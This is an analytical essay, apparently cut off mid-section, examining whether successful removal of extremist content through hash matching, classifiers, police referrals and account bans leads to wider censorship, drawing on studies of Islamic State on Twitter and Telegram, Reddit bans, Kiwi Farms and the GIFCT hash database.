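# Does success at removing extremist content lead to wider censorship? Evidence from platforms, police units and governments

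## How removal tools work and why their use might widen

Terrorist and extremist content is online material that promotes political violence, recruits for it or celebrates it. Examples include execution videos, attackers' manifestos, bombing instructions and the propaganda of groups such as Islamic State. There is no universally agreed definition. Social media companies remove such material under their own terms of service, and in some countries because the law requires it. Police forces and governments run units that find and report it. Much of the work is automated. In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand. Within 24 hours people had tried to upload versions of the video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times, and Facebook's systems had blocked about 1.2 million of those attempts, according to *Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns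 and Katzenbach, 2020).

Few people object to removing extremist content, but some worry about what else the same tools might remove. The law professor Danielle Citron (2018) gave this worry its usual name, censorship creep, in *Extremist Speech, Compelled Conformity, and Censorship Creep*. The term means the spread of a speech restriction, or of the tool that enforces it, beyond its first purpose. Whether success against extremist material leads to censorship creep depends partly on how the tools work, because some take far more work than others to adapt to a new target. A tool's operator, which may be a company, its owner, a consortium or a state agency, chooses the target. The four main ways of removing content are hash matching, classifiers, referrals and account bans.

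### Hash matching

A hash is a short numerical fingerprint of a file. A service can compare the hashes of new uploads with a list of hashes of banned files, without having to store or share the banned files themselves. This matters most for child abuse images, which are illegal to possess in many countries.

A cryptographic hash matches only the exact file, so changing one pixel prevents a match. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA or Facebook's PDQ, records features that a viewer would notice, such as shapes and corners, and stays similar when somebody resizes or re-encodes the picture. Perceptual hashes catch more copies than cryptographic ones but also produce some false matches.

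*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes how services scan for banned material. The service chooses a hashing algorithm and gives it to a curator, the body that keeps the collection of banned material. The curator hashes the collection and returns the list of hashes. The service then hashes everything users upload and checks it against the list. Matches may go to a human reviewer and, depending on local law, to the police. The curator updates the list from time to time.

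The main database for terrorist material belongs to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body created by Facebook, Google, Twitter and Microsoft. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek has criticised GIFCT's pooling of decisions, using the term "content cartels". According to GIFCT's *FAQs*, only member companies, not governments, can access the database. A match prompts a review under each member's own rules, not automatic deletion, as GIFCT's then technology director explained in Thorley (2023), *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism*.

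To use hash matching against something new, an operator needs a copy of the item and permission to add its hash to the list. The software works the same way on a beheading video and a cartoon of a president. Outsiders cannot easily spot the addition, because hashes are hard to turn back into pictures. New formats take more work. GIFCT had to develop a separate process for comparing text to cover attackers' manifestos in PDF form, and Thorley listed audio as a remaining gap. However long the list grows, hash matching can suppress a known video of a protest but not protest as a subject.

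### Classifiers

A classifier is a model that predicts whether new content falls into a category. People label a large set of examples ("hate speech", "not hate speech"), an algorithm finds statistical patterns that separate the two groups, and the service runs the resulting model on new uploads. Older filters relied on lists of banned words. Abelson and colleagues noted that Europol, the European Union's police agency, was scanning text for some 5,000 words connected with drugs and guns, and that the same list would flag hunters, gun collectors and writers if applied to everybody's messages.

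Adapting a classifier to a new target requires a definition, newly labelled examples and another round of training, often for each language. Gorwa and colleagues report that Facebook improved its Myanmar-language hate-speech classifiers after a public controversy, and that takedowns from automated flags rose 39% in six months. Adapting a classifier takes more work than adding an entry to a hash list, though a language model that can apply a written policy needs much less labelling. Unlike a hash list, a classifier can find material that nobody has catalogued, so it can be used to target a topic or a point of view.

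### Referrals

A referral is a notice from a public authority asking a platform to review content under the platform's own rules. The platform may refuse a referral, but a removal order is legally binding. Britain's Counter Terrorism Internet Referral Unit, a police team, has used referrals since 2010. Its officers search for material and report it to the company, whose moderators decide whether to remove it. According to Citron, British officials told Parliament in 2013 that they did not need formal takedown notices because the companies were so cooperative.

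An authority can widen its use of this route without a new statute or a judge's approval. It needs staff who know what to look for and a platform rule broad enough to cover what they find. If the platform's rules do not cover the material, the authority can ask the platform to change them.

### Account bans

Deplatforming means removing a person, group or community from a service, rather than single posts. The company needs either a rule that the account-holder has broken or a designation, the formal listing of a group as terrorist or extremist by a state, an international body or the company itself. Automated systems do much of the enforcement. Gorwa and colleagues report that by 2019 Twitter had closed hundreds of thousands of accounts for spreading terrorist propaganda, and that its internal spam-fighting tools had flagged 93% of them. Twitter had extended these tools beyond their first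 purpose, from junk advertising to terrorism, and hardly anyone would call that extension sinister.

To ban a new target, a platform must add a name to its list and have some way of recognising the people behind it. A bad listing does more harm than a bad hash, because a ban also removes the account-holder's lawful posts and blocks their future ones.

### Citron's diagnosis

So the technical barriers to reuse range from trivial to moderate. Citron's subject is the people who push against them.

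In 2008 the American senator Joseph Lieberman demanded that YouTube remove hundreds of al-Qaeda videos. YouTube took down eighty under its own rules and left many others up. Because of the First Amendment, Lieberman could not credibly threaten the company with a law. European governments could, and after the terrorist attacks of 2015 they warned the platforms of fines and criminal penalties. In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed with the European Commission to review reports of hate speech within 24 hours. That December the same four companies announced the shared hash database, an idea executives had rejected six months earlier, partly because they feared governments would use it to silence critics.

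European officials called the companies' commitments voluntary, but Citron regards the arrangement as coercion outside the law that let governments get the removals they wanted without a political debate or a court hearing. She names three features that would make restrictions spread. First, the arrangement's terms were vague: among the twelve organisations that reported hate speech for the Commission's first review, the share of reports that led to removal ranged from 5% for some to about 60% for others. Second, its effects were global, because terms of service apply everywhere, whereas a French court order would normally block a post only in France. The shared database made this worse by giving governments what she calls a "single point of pressure", and small companies without reviewers would probably block every match. Third, it was opaque, because an official who uses a platform's ordinary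 complaint system leaves no public record, and a person whose video is on the hash list has little chance of finding out.

Citron concedes that the American list of child abuse hashes, which ran on PhotoDNA, had not turned into a tool for censoring other things. She explains that the category was clear and the body that kept the list had expertise. If she is right, matching technology does not cause censorship creep on its own, and much depends on how the material is defined and who keeps the list.

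Citron's evidence that creep had already started is weaker, consisting mainly of a complaint by the European justice commissioner, Věra Jourová, that companies were failing to remove "online radicalisation, illegal hate speech [and] fake news". Officials were certainly asking for more than the agreement covered, but this doesn't show that companies were removing a wider range of content. In 2018, creep was still largely a prediction, and Citron proposed remedies such as clearer definitions and ombudsmen to prevent it.

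### The cost-lowering slope

*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, a 2003 article by the law professor Eugene Volokh that Citron cites, offers one explanation for why a second restriction might be easier to obtain than the first. Volokh defines a slippery slope as any situation in which decision A, which you might like, materially raises the chance that other people will bring about decision B, which you oppose. The two decisions need not be similar, and nobody has to confuse them. One of the mechanisms he describes works purely through cost.

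In his example, decision A installs street cameras and recycles the tapes daily, and decision B adds face recognition and permanent archives. Suppose 20% of voters oppose any cameras, 20% want A but not B, and 60% want B but would settle for A, and that 30% of each of the last two groups think the cameras cost too much. A proposal to go straight to B gets 42% and fails, while A gets 56% and passes. A few years later, the cameras are already installed, so their cost is no longer an objection, and B passes with 60% even though no voter has changed their mind about surveillance. The people who wanted A without B end up with B because enough of them voted for A to pass it.

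The same arithmetic applies to a removal tool. If the tool costs 100 to build and 5 for each use, an operator will build it for a first use worth 150, such as removing terrorist videos. A second use worth only 30 would not have justified building the tool, because the total cost would have been 105. Once the tool exists, the second use costs only 5, so the operator goes ahead with it.

The argument depends on the numbers. If the second use needs a new classifier and costs 40, the operator still turns it down, which is why the differences between the four routes matter. If the first use is worth only 90, it cannot justify the tool alone, but the two uses together are worth 120 and cost 110, so people who want the second use have a reason to campaign for the first. These values measure only what each use is worth to the operator. They leave out the loss to someone whose lawful post is removed,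 unless an appeal, an audit or a court makes the operator bear it, and each of these would raise the second use's cost above 5.

Volokh suggests similar safeguards. A government could deliberately buy cameras that do not work with face recognition. A constitutional right could also rule out the later, broader policy (B), which might make people more willing to accept the first one (A).

Some people openly make this kind of cost argument. Thorley argued that the technology and standards behind hash-sharing should not be "just confined to addressing terrorism and violent extremism", because a common approach across types of harm would make such systems simpler for companies to adopt. The other harms he mentioned were child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. A sensible engineer would say the same about any expensive system, so the case for wider use can arise without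 any underhand motive.

### Capacity and pressure

The worked example describes a capacity effect. Capacity is the technology, staff, lists and procedures that make further removals easier. Pressure is the demand from governments, the public or owners to use existing capacity on more content. A company that has never removed a category of material at scale can tell a minister that it is impossible. A visible success can increase pressure by making that claim harder to defend. By 2020 YouTube was reporting that machine learning had flagged 98% of the videos it removed for violent extremism. The figure doesn't measure how much the system missed, but a company that publishes it will struggle to claim that the next removal is impossible. It has to argue instead that the material should stay up, which is much less comfortable when the speech is unpleasant.

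Each effect can occur without the other. An engineer can add a category because it is cheap, even if nobody has asked for it. A minister can point to the success of video matching and demand the removal of something that needs an entirely new system. In the example, a threatened fine might raise the value of the second use from 30 to 130, and the operator would then pay the full 105 even if no tool existed. Abelson and colleagues, writing about scanning on users' own devices, warned that "once capabilities are built, reasons will be found to make use of them". They may well be right, but their warning does not separate uses added because they are cheap from uses added because a government demands them.

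Some early evidence suggests that success creates pressure for more removal. According to Citron, Europol set up its own referral unit in 2015 "given the success" of the British one. In a shorter version of her argument for the Cato Institute, she predicted that European regulators would keep demanding more for the same reason. However, the Europol case shows a new operator adopting the method, rather than an existing operator taking on new targets.

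Failure also produces pressure. In December 2016 the Commission found that the platforms had reviewed only 40% of hate-speech reports within 24 hours and removed 28% of the reported material, and Jourová responded by hinting at legislation. Volokh's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2022) illustrates how this can happen with people who would prefer to keep marijuana legal but, once it is banned, want the ban enforced, harshly if necessary. A rise in demands after a tool appears is therefore weak evidence that the tool's success caused them. Showing that it did requires evidence that somebody used the success as an argument.

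### Other explanations, and a test for creep

A removal tool's scope may also widen because it was originally too narrow. GIFCT's database at first focused on groups on a United Nations list, so it contained mostly material from Islamist organisations. In 2021 GIFCT announced that it would add attackers' manifestos and material from white supremacists and far-right militias, as Culliford (2021) reported for Reuters. Anyone who considers a neo-Nazi's massacre terrorism will see this as at least a partial correction of bias.

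Both uses may instead result from one political shift that would have happened without the tool. The timing of events in 2016 fits this explanation quite well. The hate-speech agreement came in May and the database in December, so the database's success cannot explain the agreement. The attacks of 2015 and the threats of legislation that followed could explain both. Volokh left detailed case studies out of his article because it is "generally very hard to tell" whether a first step caused a later one or the later one would have happened anyway. He also pointed out that a first step can make the next one less likely, by rousing opponents or by working badly.

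Distinguishing function creep from correction requires a criterion other than whether one likes the result. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops, in *The concept of function creep* (2021), defines function creep as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. An essay from the AI Now Institute argues that such change should not be treated as exceptional, because repurposing is how algorithmic systems normally operate. Even if that is so, a normal change can still need justification.

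Koops's definition suggests two tests for extending a tool to new material. The first is whether the original reason for the tool, applied regardless of whose side the speaker is on, would have covered that material. The second is whether the operator announced the change and argued for it early enough for people to object before it took effect. An extension that passes both tests is a correction, or at least an honest policy decision, while one that fails both is creep. GIFCT's 2021 extension passes the second test because GIFCT announced it in advance. It passes the first easily for the manifestos of mass murderers, but less easily for everything published by a militia, because the answer depends on what each document promotes. Mixed results like this are likely to be common.

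Five questions gather the evidence needed to apply these tests and to separate capacity, pressure and coincidence:

- What was the first scope? The answer has to come from documents of the time, because operators tend to describe the original purpose more broadly once they have moved past it.
- What did the operator add, and did the addition run on the same tool? If it needed new staff, new software and a new law, lower costs explain little.
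- Who asked? An addition that nobody outside requested points to capacity. A minister's letter points to pressure.
- Did anyone cite the earlier success? This is the most direct evidence that success itself did some of the work, though people also cite precedents for decisions they have already made.
- What resisted? Where an operator had a cheap tool and a powerful petitioner and still refused, the obstacle might be a law, a contract, a curator with a narrow mandate, or simply a company that expected to lose customers.

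## The removal of Islamic State and far-right accounts: what the studies measured

The belief that removing extremists from social media works is based on a fairly small body of research, mostly about Twitter, Telegram and Reddit. Researchers usually measured how many followers a group's supporters had, how much they posted and how long their accounts lasted. By those measures, the removals generally succeeded, though less completely than some politicians have claimed. Very few studies measured the effects on violence, belief or lawful users.

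### Islamic State on Twitter

Twitter began suspending Islamic State accounts in 2014 and stepped up the effort in 2015. In *The Islamic State's Diminishing Returns on Twitter*, Berger and Perez (2016) tested whether suspended English-speaking supporters would simply open new accounts. They drew their sample from a list kept by a user called Baqiya Shoutout, which helped supporters returning from suspension find each other again. The researchers checked the list on and off from June 2015, and almost daily from 21 August to 21 September, when it usually contained more than 1,000 accounts.

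Berger and Perez found that the network had stopped growing. The average account's follower count ranged from 327 to 480 during the study and levelled out at about 350. Average tweets per day fell from about 14.5 in June to 5.5 at the end. From late August Twitter was suspending about 1.8% of the list per day, enough to remove roughly two in five accounts within a month. Berger and Perez also followed the four users whom Twitter had suspended most often. All four declined, and two stayed well below their earlier levels even when Twitter left their new accounts alone for several days. Baqiya Shoutout's instructions to returning users treated rebuilding a following as harder than opening an account.

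The list was a rough sample. It included some people who plainly opposed Islamic State, so Berger and Perez dropped every account with more than 9,500 followers. They had no comparison group, and they acknowledge that a general loss of interest in Islamic State could have caused some of the decline, although they credit suspensions with most of it.

In *Disrupting Daesh*, Conway, Khawaja, Lakhani and colleagues (2018) measured how long accounts supporting Islamic State survived, with accounts supporting other jihadist groups as a comparison group. Between February and April 2017 they used software to pick out likely jihadist accounts, which analysts then checked. This gave them 722 accounts that supported Islamic State and 451 that supported other groups, including the Taliban, al-Shabaab and the Syrian group Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham.

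| | Islamic State accounts | Other jihadist accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended within 5 days of creation | over 25% | under 1% |
| Suspended within 70 days | about 65% | under 20% |

Conway and colleagues found that Twitter removed at least 63% of Islamic State accounts over four months. An earlier study of 20,000 accounts in 2014 and 2015 had recorded a loss of 3.4% in five months. The median account had 14 followers, compared with 177 in 2014. They concluded that the once lively community of supporters on Twitter had almost ceased to exist.

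Twitter had broken up a community of supporters, but the distribution of propaganda was harder to stop. On 3 April 2017 the team found 153 accounts posting links to that day's official propaganda. All of them were still active at seven the next morning, so anyone who wanted the links had several hours to get them. The team found 35% still active at midnight, by which time supporters had opened a similar number of new accounts for the next day's links.

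These figures are biased in both directions. Twitter closed some accounts within minutes, before the researchers could record them, so the true suspension rate was higher. But Islamic State was losing territory at the time, so it would probably have lost followers whatever Twitter did. The Program on Extremism's *Digital Decay* (2017), which covered 845,646 tweets by 1,782 English-language accounts, also found a decline but described it as "nonlinear" and warned against treating it as simple proof that Twitter's policy had worked.

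The University of Sussex's *Disrupting the online activity of extremist and terrorist organisations* describes a follow-up project by much of the same team. It reports that Twitter suspended 94% of accounts supporting Islamic State during the study, but only 23% of those supporting Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, 10% of those supporting the Taliban and 7% of those supporting the Syrian rebel group Ahrar al-Sham. Twitter had an effective system for removing one jihadist group but made much less use of it against the others, which is evidence against censorship creep even among the most similar groups. A lack of pressure over the other groups is a plausible explanation, since Conway and colleagues note that many counterterrorism professionals had narrowed their attention to Islamic State.

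### Europol's actions against Telegram

Many suspended supporters moved to Telegram, a messaging app. In September 2015 Telegram had introduced channels, which let one sender broadcast to an unlimited audience, and Islamic State opened one within four days. But Berger and Perez quote a supporter who complained that "No one will enter your channel except the Ansar", meaning people who already agreed, and urged others to return to Twitter and Facebook, where the general public was.

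Europol organised two "Action Days" against jihadist networks on Telegram, in October 2018 and November 2019. (The BBC's *Europol disrupts Islamic State propaganda machine* dates the earlier disruption to April and December 2018.) *How Telegram Disruption Impacts Jihadist Platform Migration* (Amarasingam, Maher and Winter, 2021) measured the results using 7.8 million posts from 1,911 jihadist channels and groups. The 2018 action had only a modest effect, apart from a rise in links to other sites. After the 2019 action, the number of posts and of people posting fell sharply, and both were still down when the researchers wrote their report.

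The new channels are the best clue to the difference. After the 2018 action, supporters created 12, which lasted an average of 302 days and carried 4.6 posts a day. After the 2019 action, they created 105, which lasted an average of 14 days and carried 56.8 posts a day. Multiplying these averages gives a rough estimate of 1,400 posts over the life of a 2018 channel and 800 over the life of a 2019 one. Supporters were evidently posting as fast as they could in 2019, but they had lost the time to build an audience, because a channel would be gone in about two weeks and its followers would need a new link.

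Telegram kept closing jihadist channels in 2019. GNET (2020), the research arm of GIFCT, quotes a participant in the action who described gradually building "a channel of communication and cooperation with Telegram". National authorities took enforcement action offline at the same time. Pressure on the channels had been far lighter in 2018. In December of that year, Online Jihad's *After the hype, what about the data?* reported that the average jihadist channel on Telegram was more than a year old, despite talk of mass removals.

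Amarasingam and colleagues conclude that takedowns are effective when they are coordinated, sustained and combined with police work. That seems right, although two actions are too few to show how much each factor contributed. Islamic State had also lost its last Syrian territory in March 2019 and its leader in October, which may have made its supporters less willing to rebuild.

*Mapping the Jihadist Information Ecosystem*, from the British defence institute RUSI, was more critical of the removal approach, calling it "whack-a-mole". It recommended that companies share web addresses leading to jihadist content across many platforms. The paper thus used the perceived failure of one removal system to argue for a larger one aimed at the same material.

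### Hate forums on Reddit

Reddit consists of user-run forums called subreddits. It had long allowed nearly any legal content, but in 2015 it adopted an anti-harassment policy and closed several forums, including r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked overweight people, and the racist r/CoonTown. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) examined whether members of these two forums had taken their abuse elsewhere on the site. They used more than 100 million posts and comments, built a list of hate words typical of the two forums, and compared the members' later behaviour with that of a control group.

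Members of the banned forums were more likely than the control group to abandon their accounts. Those who stayed cut their use of hate words by at least 80%, and former members of r/fatpeoplehate cut theirs by 90.63%, as Gizmodo reported. Users quickly set up replacement forums, and Reddit quickly closed them, according to *Behavior Change in Response to Subreddit Bans and External Events* (2021). Those closures probably contributed to the fall too. A word list can miss people who switch to new slang, but a fall this large is hard to explain by new slang alone.

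This design could not show what the departing users did next. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver, Zannettou and colleagues, 2021) followed two communities that left Reddit for their own websites after Reddit sanctioned them: r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, a strongly misogynist forum. The researchers matched users across the old and new sites and looked for sudden changes in activity at the time of the move. Participation fell in both communities, but the posts of users who moved to the new Trump site became more toxic, according to a classifier for abusive language.

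In June 2020 Reddit closed thousands of hateful forums at once but did not ban their users. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, examined nearly all the comments on Reddit and found that the closures reduced hate speech without lowering engagement. They conclude that this kind of moderation can be in a platform's own interest. If they are right, removal costs a platform less than Volokh's arithmetic would suggest with only software and staff counted. A company that expects to lose users has a commercial reason to refuse the next removal, and this result weakens that reason, at least for material that most users dislike.

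Findings from Reddit may not apply to other platforms, and researchers have studied it so much partly because its data were easy to get. In *The Big Ban Theory*, Cerulli, Cima and colleagues (2026) describe the findings on moderation as mixed and point out that most studies cover only one or a few interventions. Their dataset covers 25 interventions between 2015 and 2023, with nearly 39 million messages from about 339,000 users. They chose cases that earlier researchers had already studied, so the dataset partly reflects those researchers' choices. They also report that platforms have sharply reduced researchers' access to data, which makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's claims about its own success.

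### Hate groups and public figures

Daniel Robert Thomas and Laila Wahedi, who worked at Meta, had access to data that outsiders lack. Their paper *Disrupting Hate* (2023) examines six occasions on which Facebook removed known members of banned hate organisations. It compares changes in the behaviour of each organisation's audience with changes among other users over the same period. On average, the audience both saw and produced less hateful content. The people closest to the removed members showed signs of a backlash at first, but they too became less engaged over time. This is stronger evidence than follower counts because it measures how the remaining audience behaved. However, the study covers only Facebook, and Meta was in effect evaluating its own removals.

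After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts. Stefan McCabe and colleagues (2024) studied the effect in *Post-January 6th Deplatforming Reduced the Reach of Misinformation on Twitter*, using a panel of more than 500,000 active users. Misinformation from the banned accounts fell, and people who had followed those accounts also shared less of it. Many other heavy sharers of misinformation left Twitter voluntarily. McCabe and colleagues could not determine how much of the decline the bans had caused, because the riot and its aftermath happened at the same time.

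By then, the purpose of the measurement had changed. Twitter acted in response to political violence, but the researchers judged the result by how much false news people shared.

Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2024), in *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them*, tried to measure reach across the whole internet. They collected 165 bans of 101 public figures, mostly from news stories shared on Reddit, and tracked Google searches for each person and visits to the person's Wikipedia page. They compared people already banned with people whom platforms would ban later. They estimate that after twelve months a ban had reduced Google searches by 63% (95% confidence interval 46% to 75%) and Wikipedia visits by 43% (24% to 57%). Temporary bans also reduced attention, and bans for spreading misinformation seemed to reduce it more than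 bans for other reasons.

This study is the best answer to the complaint that researchers look only at the platform that imposed the ban. It relies on the assumption that attention to the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. That is a strong assumption when a company bans someone at the height of a scandal, because public interest would have faded anyway. People also search for those they disagree with, so searches don't measure support.

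### Where the banned users went

Tamar Mitts's *Safe Havens for Hate* (2025) focuses on migration between platforms. She argues that extremist groups exploit differences in platforms' rules, building support on lightly moderated services while keeping a milder presence on the large ones. Her argument supports joint action by platforms, since more consistent rules would close these gaps, but such rules would also leave a wrongly banned speaker with fewer places to go.

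Some users move to other sites after a ban. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (Ahmed, 2026) reports activity on Voat, a near-copy of Reddit with very little moderation. The r/fatpeoplehate community on Voat had 180 posts and comments in the 90 days before Reddit's ban and 46,750 in the 90 days after. For GreatAwakening, a forum devoted to the QAnon conspiracy theory, the figure rose from 3,727 to 36,051. Ahmed did not match individual users between the sites and cautions against treating every rise in activity as migration.

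Even so, Voat was tiny compared with Reddit. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues, 2025) compared six of Voat's general-interest forums, on subjects such as gaming and funny pictures, with the same forums on Reddit, which had about 158 times as much activity. The number of regular users on the Voat forums peaked at 11,267 just after the first big ban, then fell to between 2,000 and 3,000. Reddit improved, but average toxicity in these Voat forums doubled over the period, which made them worse for people who had gone there to talk about games. In most months fewer than 5% of newcomers became central members, so newcomers seem to have changed the forums through their numbers. The researchers could not distinguish people who had left Reddit from other newcomers, so they cannot be sure how much of the change the bans caused.

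Users who move to another platform after a ban do not always become more toxic. Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023), in *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media*, studied Gettr, a site similar to Twitter and popular with the American right. They compared 454 prominent users whom Twitter had banned with 1,588 who still had Twitter accounts. On an average day, 53% of the banned group were active on Gettr, compared with 10% of the others. But the banned group's posts were no more toxic than the others', and people with accounts on both sites were more toxic on Twitter, where they could argue with opponents. The bans seem to have produced committed Gettr users without making them more toxic there.

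Some users join a fringe site after a ban but keep posting on the original platform, which complicates any measure that covers only one platform. *Understanding Online Migration Decisions Following the Banning of Radical Communities* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) examined about 140,000 users of r/The_Donald and r/fatpeoplehate. The toxicity or anger of a user's past posts helped predict whether they would join the fringe site, but their ties to other members mattered more for whether they would also stay on Reddit. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that people who joined the new Trump site and kept posting on Reddit became more toxic on Reddit as well.

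Moving to another platform is also difficult. When neo-Nazi groups feared a crackdown on Telegram, one group with more than 13,000 subscribers there set up on another service, where it had attracted nearly 1,000, according to *Neo-Nazi accelerationists seek new digital refuge amid looming Telegram crackdown*, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. Islamic State supporters had earlier failed to establish themselves on an app called TamTam. A ban generally leaves a group with a much smaller audience, which is probably more committed and sometimes more extreme.

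### Kiwi Farms

A forum that runs its own website is harder to remove than a social media account, because its owner holds the backups. Kiwi Farms is the largest and longest-running forum devoted to harassment, and several of its targets have killed themselves. In August 2022 a member falsely reported to Canadian police that a transgender activist had committed murders, and armed officers went to her home. She started a campaign to get technology companies to stop serving the site. On 3 September Cloudflare, which protects websites from floods of hostile traffic, stopped serving it. Other companies followed, including some of the world's largest carriers of internet traffic.

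In *No Easy Way Out* (2023), Vu, Hutchings and Anderson used a complete copy of the forum's public posts, 10.1 million since 2013, along with web traffic data and the forum's Telegram chats. The site went down completely for a week in September and another in October, then came back. The campaigners lost interest, and users returned to the main address.

Activity, active users and traffic on the forum all fell by about half. Roughly 87% of casual users left, while half of the core members stayed. Vu and colleagues call this a failure, as do many accounts of the episode, and the campaigners did fail to shut the forum down. By the measures used in most of the studies above, however, cutting an Islamic State network on Twitter in half would have counted as a success. For the people the forum's members harass, what matters is whether the remaining core did less harm, which post counts don't measure.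 The disruption also attracted newcomers whose posts grew more toxic over their first few weeks.

Removal also spread to the harassment forum Kiwi Farms, even though earlier removals had had little success. Cloudflare and other companies had cut off the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer in 2017 and the message board 8chan in 2019, but both soon reappeared. When companies took similar action against Kiwi Farms, Cloudflare publicly cited an "immediate threat to human life". The companies were responding to a public campaign rather than a government. Vu and colleagues find it notable that they gave way, because they had resisted considerable pressure from governments in the past.

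### What reach leaves out

None of these studies measured whether removing accounts prevented an attack. Conway and colleagues say that opportunities for recruitment and attack planning on Twitter had "probably" decreased, which is reasonable but inferred from the collapse of the network. Attacks are rare and have many causes, so even a large effect would be very hard to detect. A smaller and more secretive network may also be harder for the police to watch. Conway and colleagues mention that some intelligence professionals would rather leave accounts up for this reason.

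Evidence on how removals affect belief is anecdotal. In VOX-Pol's *Telegram Deplatforming ISIS Has Given Them Something to Fight For*, a researcher who had kept in touch with Islamic State supporters describes what became of some of them after the removals on Twitter. One had married and was expecting a child, and another "got busy with school". Losing the online community apparently freed them to do other things. Others took it as a reason to carry on, as the title indicates, but nobody knows how many people responded in each way.

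For research on censorship, the most serious omission from these studies is the removal of lawful speakers. Conway and colleagues excluded journalists and academics who shared Islamic State material for information. This was sensible if the aim was to measure Islamic State, but the results would be the same if Twitter had suspended every one of those journalists. Baqiya Shoutout's list included opponents of Islamic State, and Berger and Perez did not report how many of them Twitter suspended. A company could raise its success rate on these measures by banning people more carelessly, and the measures would not show how many lawful speakers it had banned.

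Companies' own figures are weaker evidence still. Telegram said it had banned 106,573 Islamic State bots and channels between December 2016 and May 2018, but Conway and colleagues point out that this number means little unless we know how many there were in total. Facebook announced in 2017 that it removed 99% of Islamic State and al-Qaeda material before any user reported it, but that figure, like YouTube's 98%, leaves out whatever the company missed.

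### Who used the results

The clearest evidence that Conway and colleagues' research influenced policy comes from Britain, where the Home Office commissioned it and paid for the follow-up. The University of Sussex, in a document written for a national assessment of research, says the findings helped persuade ministers that Twitter was removing terrorist content effectively and that they should concentrate on smaller platforms. Universities have an incentive to exaggerate in such documents, but some of the links are on the public record. A United Nations counterterrorism body cited the research in 2018 when it recommended more support for small platforms, and a report for the European Parliament cited it while calling for action across many platforms at once. Facebook's head of counterterrorism policy mentioned the research in an interview as a sign that the company's matching of photos and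 videos was working.

All of these people wanted to extend removal to more services or more jihadist groups, without changing the type of material removed. The first test for creep is whether the tool's original purpose would have covered the extension. These extensions are easy to defend under that test, because a beheading video is the same video when it appears on a small file-sharing site.

On 30 November 2017 the home secretary, Amber Rudd, told Parliament during questions about online hate speech that "Twitter now takes down 95% of illegal material with artificial intelligence" (Parallel Parliament, *Online Hate Speech*). She called this an important breakthrough in taking down "this hate", then said that "more needs to be done". Sussex suggests that she was echoing its researchers' estimate that Twitter removed more than 90% of pro-Islamic State accounts. A likelier source is Twitter's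 own report from that September, which said that internal tools had flagged 95% of the accounts it suspended for promoting terrorism. Both figures concern terrorism-related accounts rather than illegal material in general, and Twitter's does not measure how much terrorist material it caught.

The same kind of argument appears elsewhere in British politics that year. IRIS Merlin, a European legal newsletter, reported that a committee of MPs had criticised Google for using its technology to identify illegal or extreme material on behalf of advertisers but not to remove illegal content proactively. The MPs treated Google's existing capacity as a reason to demand more removal. When a committee urged ministers to strengthen the law on illegal material online, the UK Government began its reply by describing its record on terrorist content. These examples provide the evidence missing from Citron's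 account that politicians use success or capacity in one area as an argument in another, but they do not show that a platform removed anything extra as a result.

*Hate speech, Censorship, and Freedom of Speech* (2022) recounts how Reddit widened its rules to cover harassment in 2015 and violent content in 2017. By 2018, it says, the company was also restricting forums devoted to Holocaust denial and other "hoaxes". Reddit quarantined these forums, which left them open but added a warning and removed them from search results. It announced the changes publicly. The 2015 bans could have encouraged the company to go further, but so could growing public criticism, and no announcement in that account cites the research on the bans.

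No official, regulator or company is known to have cited these deplatforming studies as a reason to remove misinformation, but researchers have made the connection themselves. McCabe and colleagues measured how the Capitol bans affected the spread of misinformation, and wrote that their results indicated the capacity of platforms to control it and, more generally, to regulate public discourse. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that bans for misinformation seemed to work especially well, and advised platforms to consider temporary bans for influencers whose presence online causes harm. Anyone arguing for wider removal could cite this advice, but platforms had begun banning people for misinformation before either paper appeared, so the papers cannot have started the practice.

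## The shared database of terrorist content run by technology companies

Most removals on Twitter, Telegram and Reddit were decisions by one company about its own service. With a shared database, a file that one company has judged to be terrorist content sets off an alert at others. GIFCT's database held about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025. The database is a useful test for censorship creep because GIFCT publishes its inclusion criteria and dates the changes to them, although outsiders cannot see the entries.

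### From refusal to launch

In 2016 the big platforms could model a database of terrorist content on the child abuse hash lists that ran on PhotoDNA. *The Rise of Content Cartels* (Douek, 2020) recounts that supporters of the database cited the success of those lists. Executives hesitated, partly because governments disagree about who is a terrorist. One entry in a joint database could remove a legitimate image from many services at once. A technology executive predicted that when governments heard about the database "they would all come knocking".

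The four companies announced the database that December anyway. They founded GIFCT in 2017, and it became an independent organisation in 2020. Douek traces its creation directly to European threats of legislation after the attacks in Paris in November 2015 and Brussels in March 2016. The European Union later passed a law on terrorist content.

PhotoDNA's success did help to produce the shared database, because people cited it as an argument for building one. But the executives already knew about PhotoDNA when they turned the idea down. According to Douek, public opinion shifted and governments applied more pressure after that. PhotoDNA probably influenced the form of the companies' response more than the decision to respond. As Douek points out, they could have competed to build the best removal technology instead of sharing a database.

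At first, the founders avoided having to define terrorist content themselves by using the UN Security Council's sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. Members could share only images and videos produced by groups on that list.

### How members add, dispute and remove hashes

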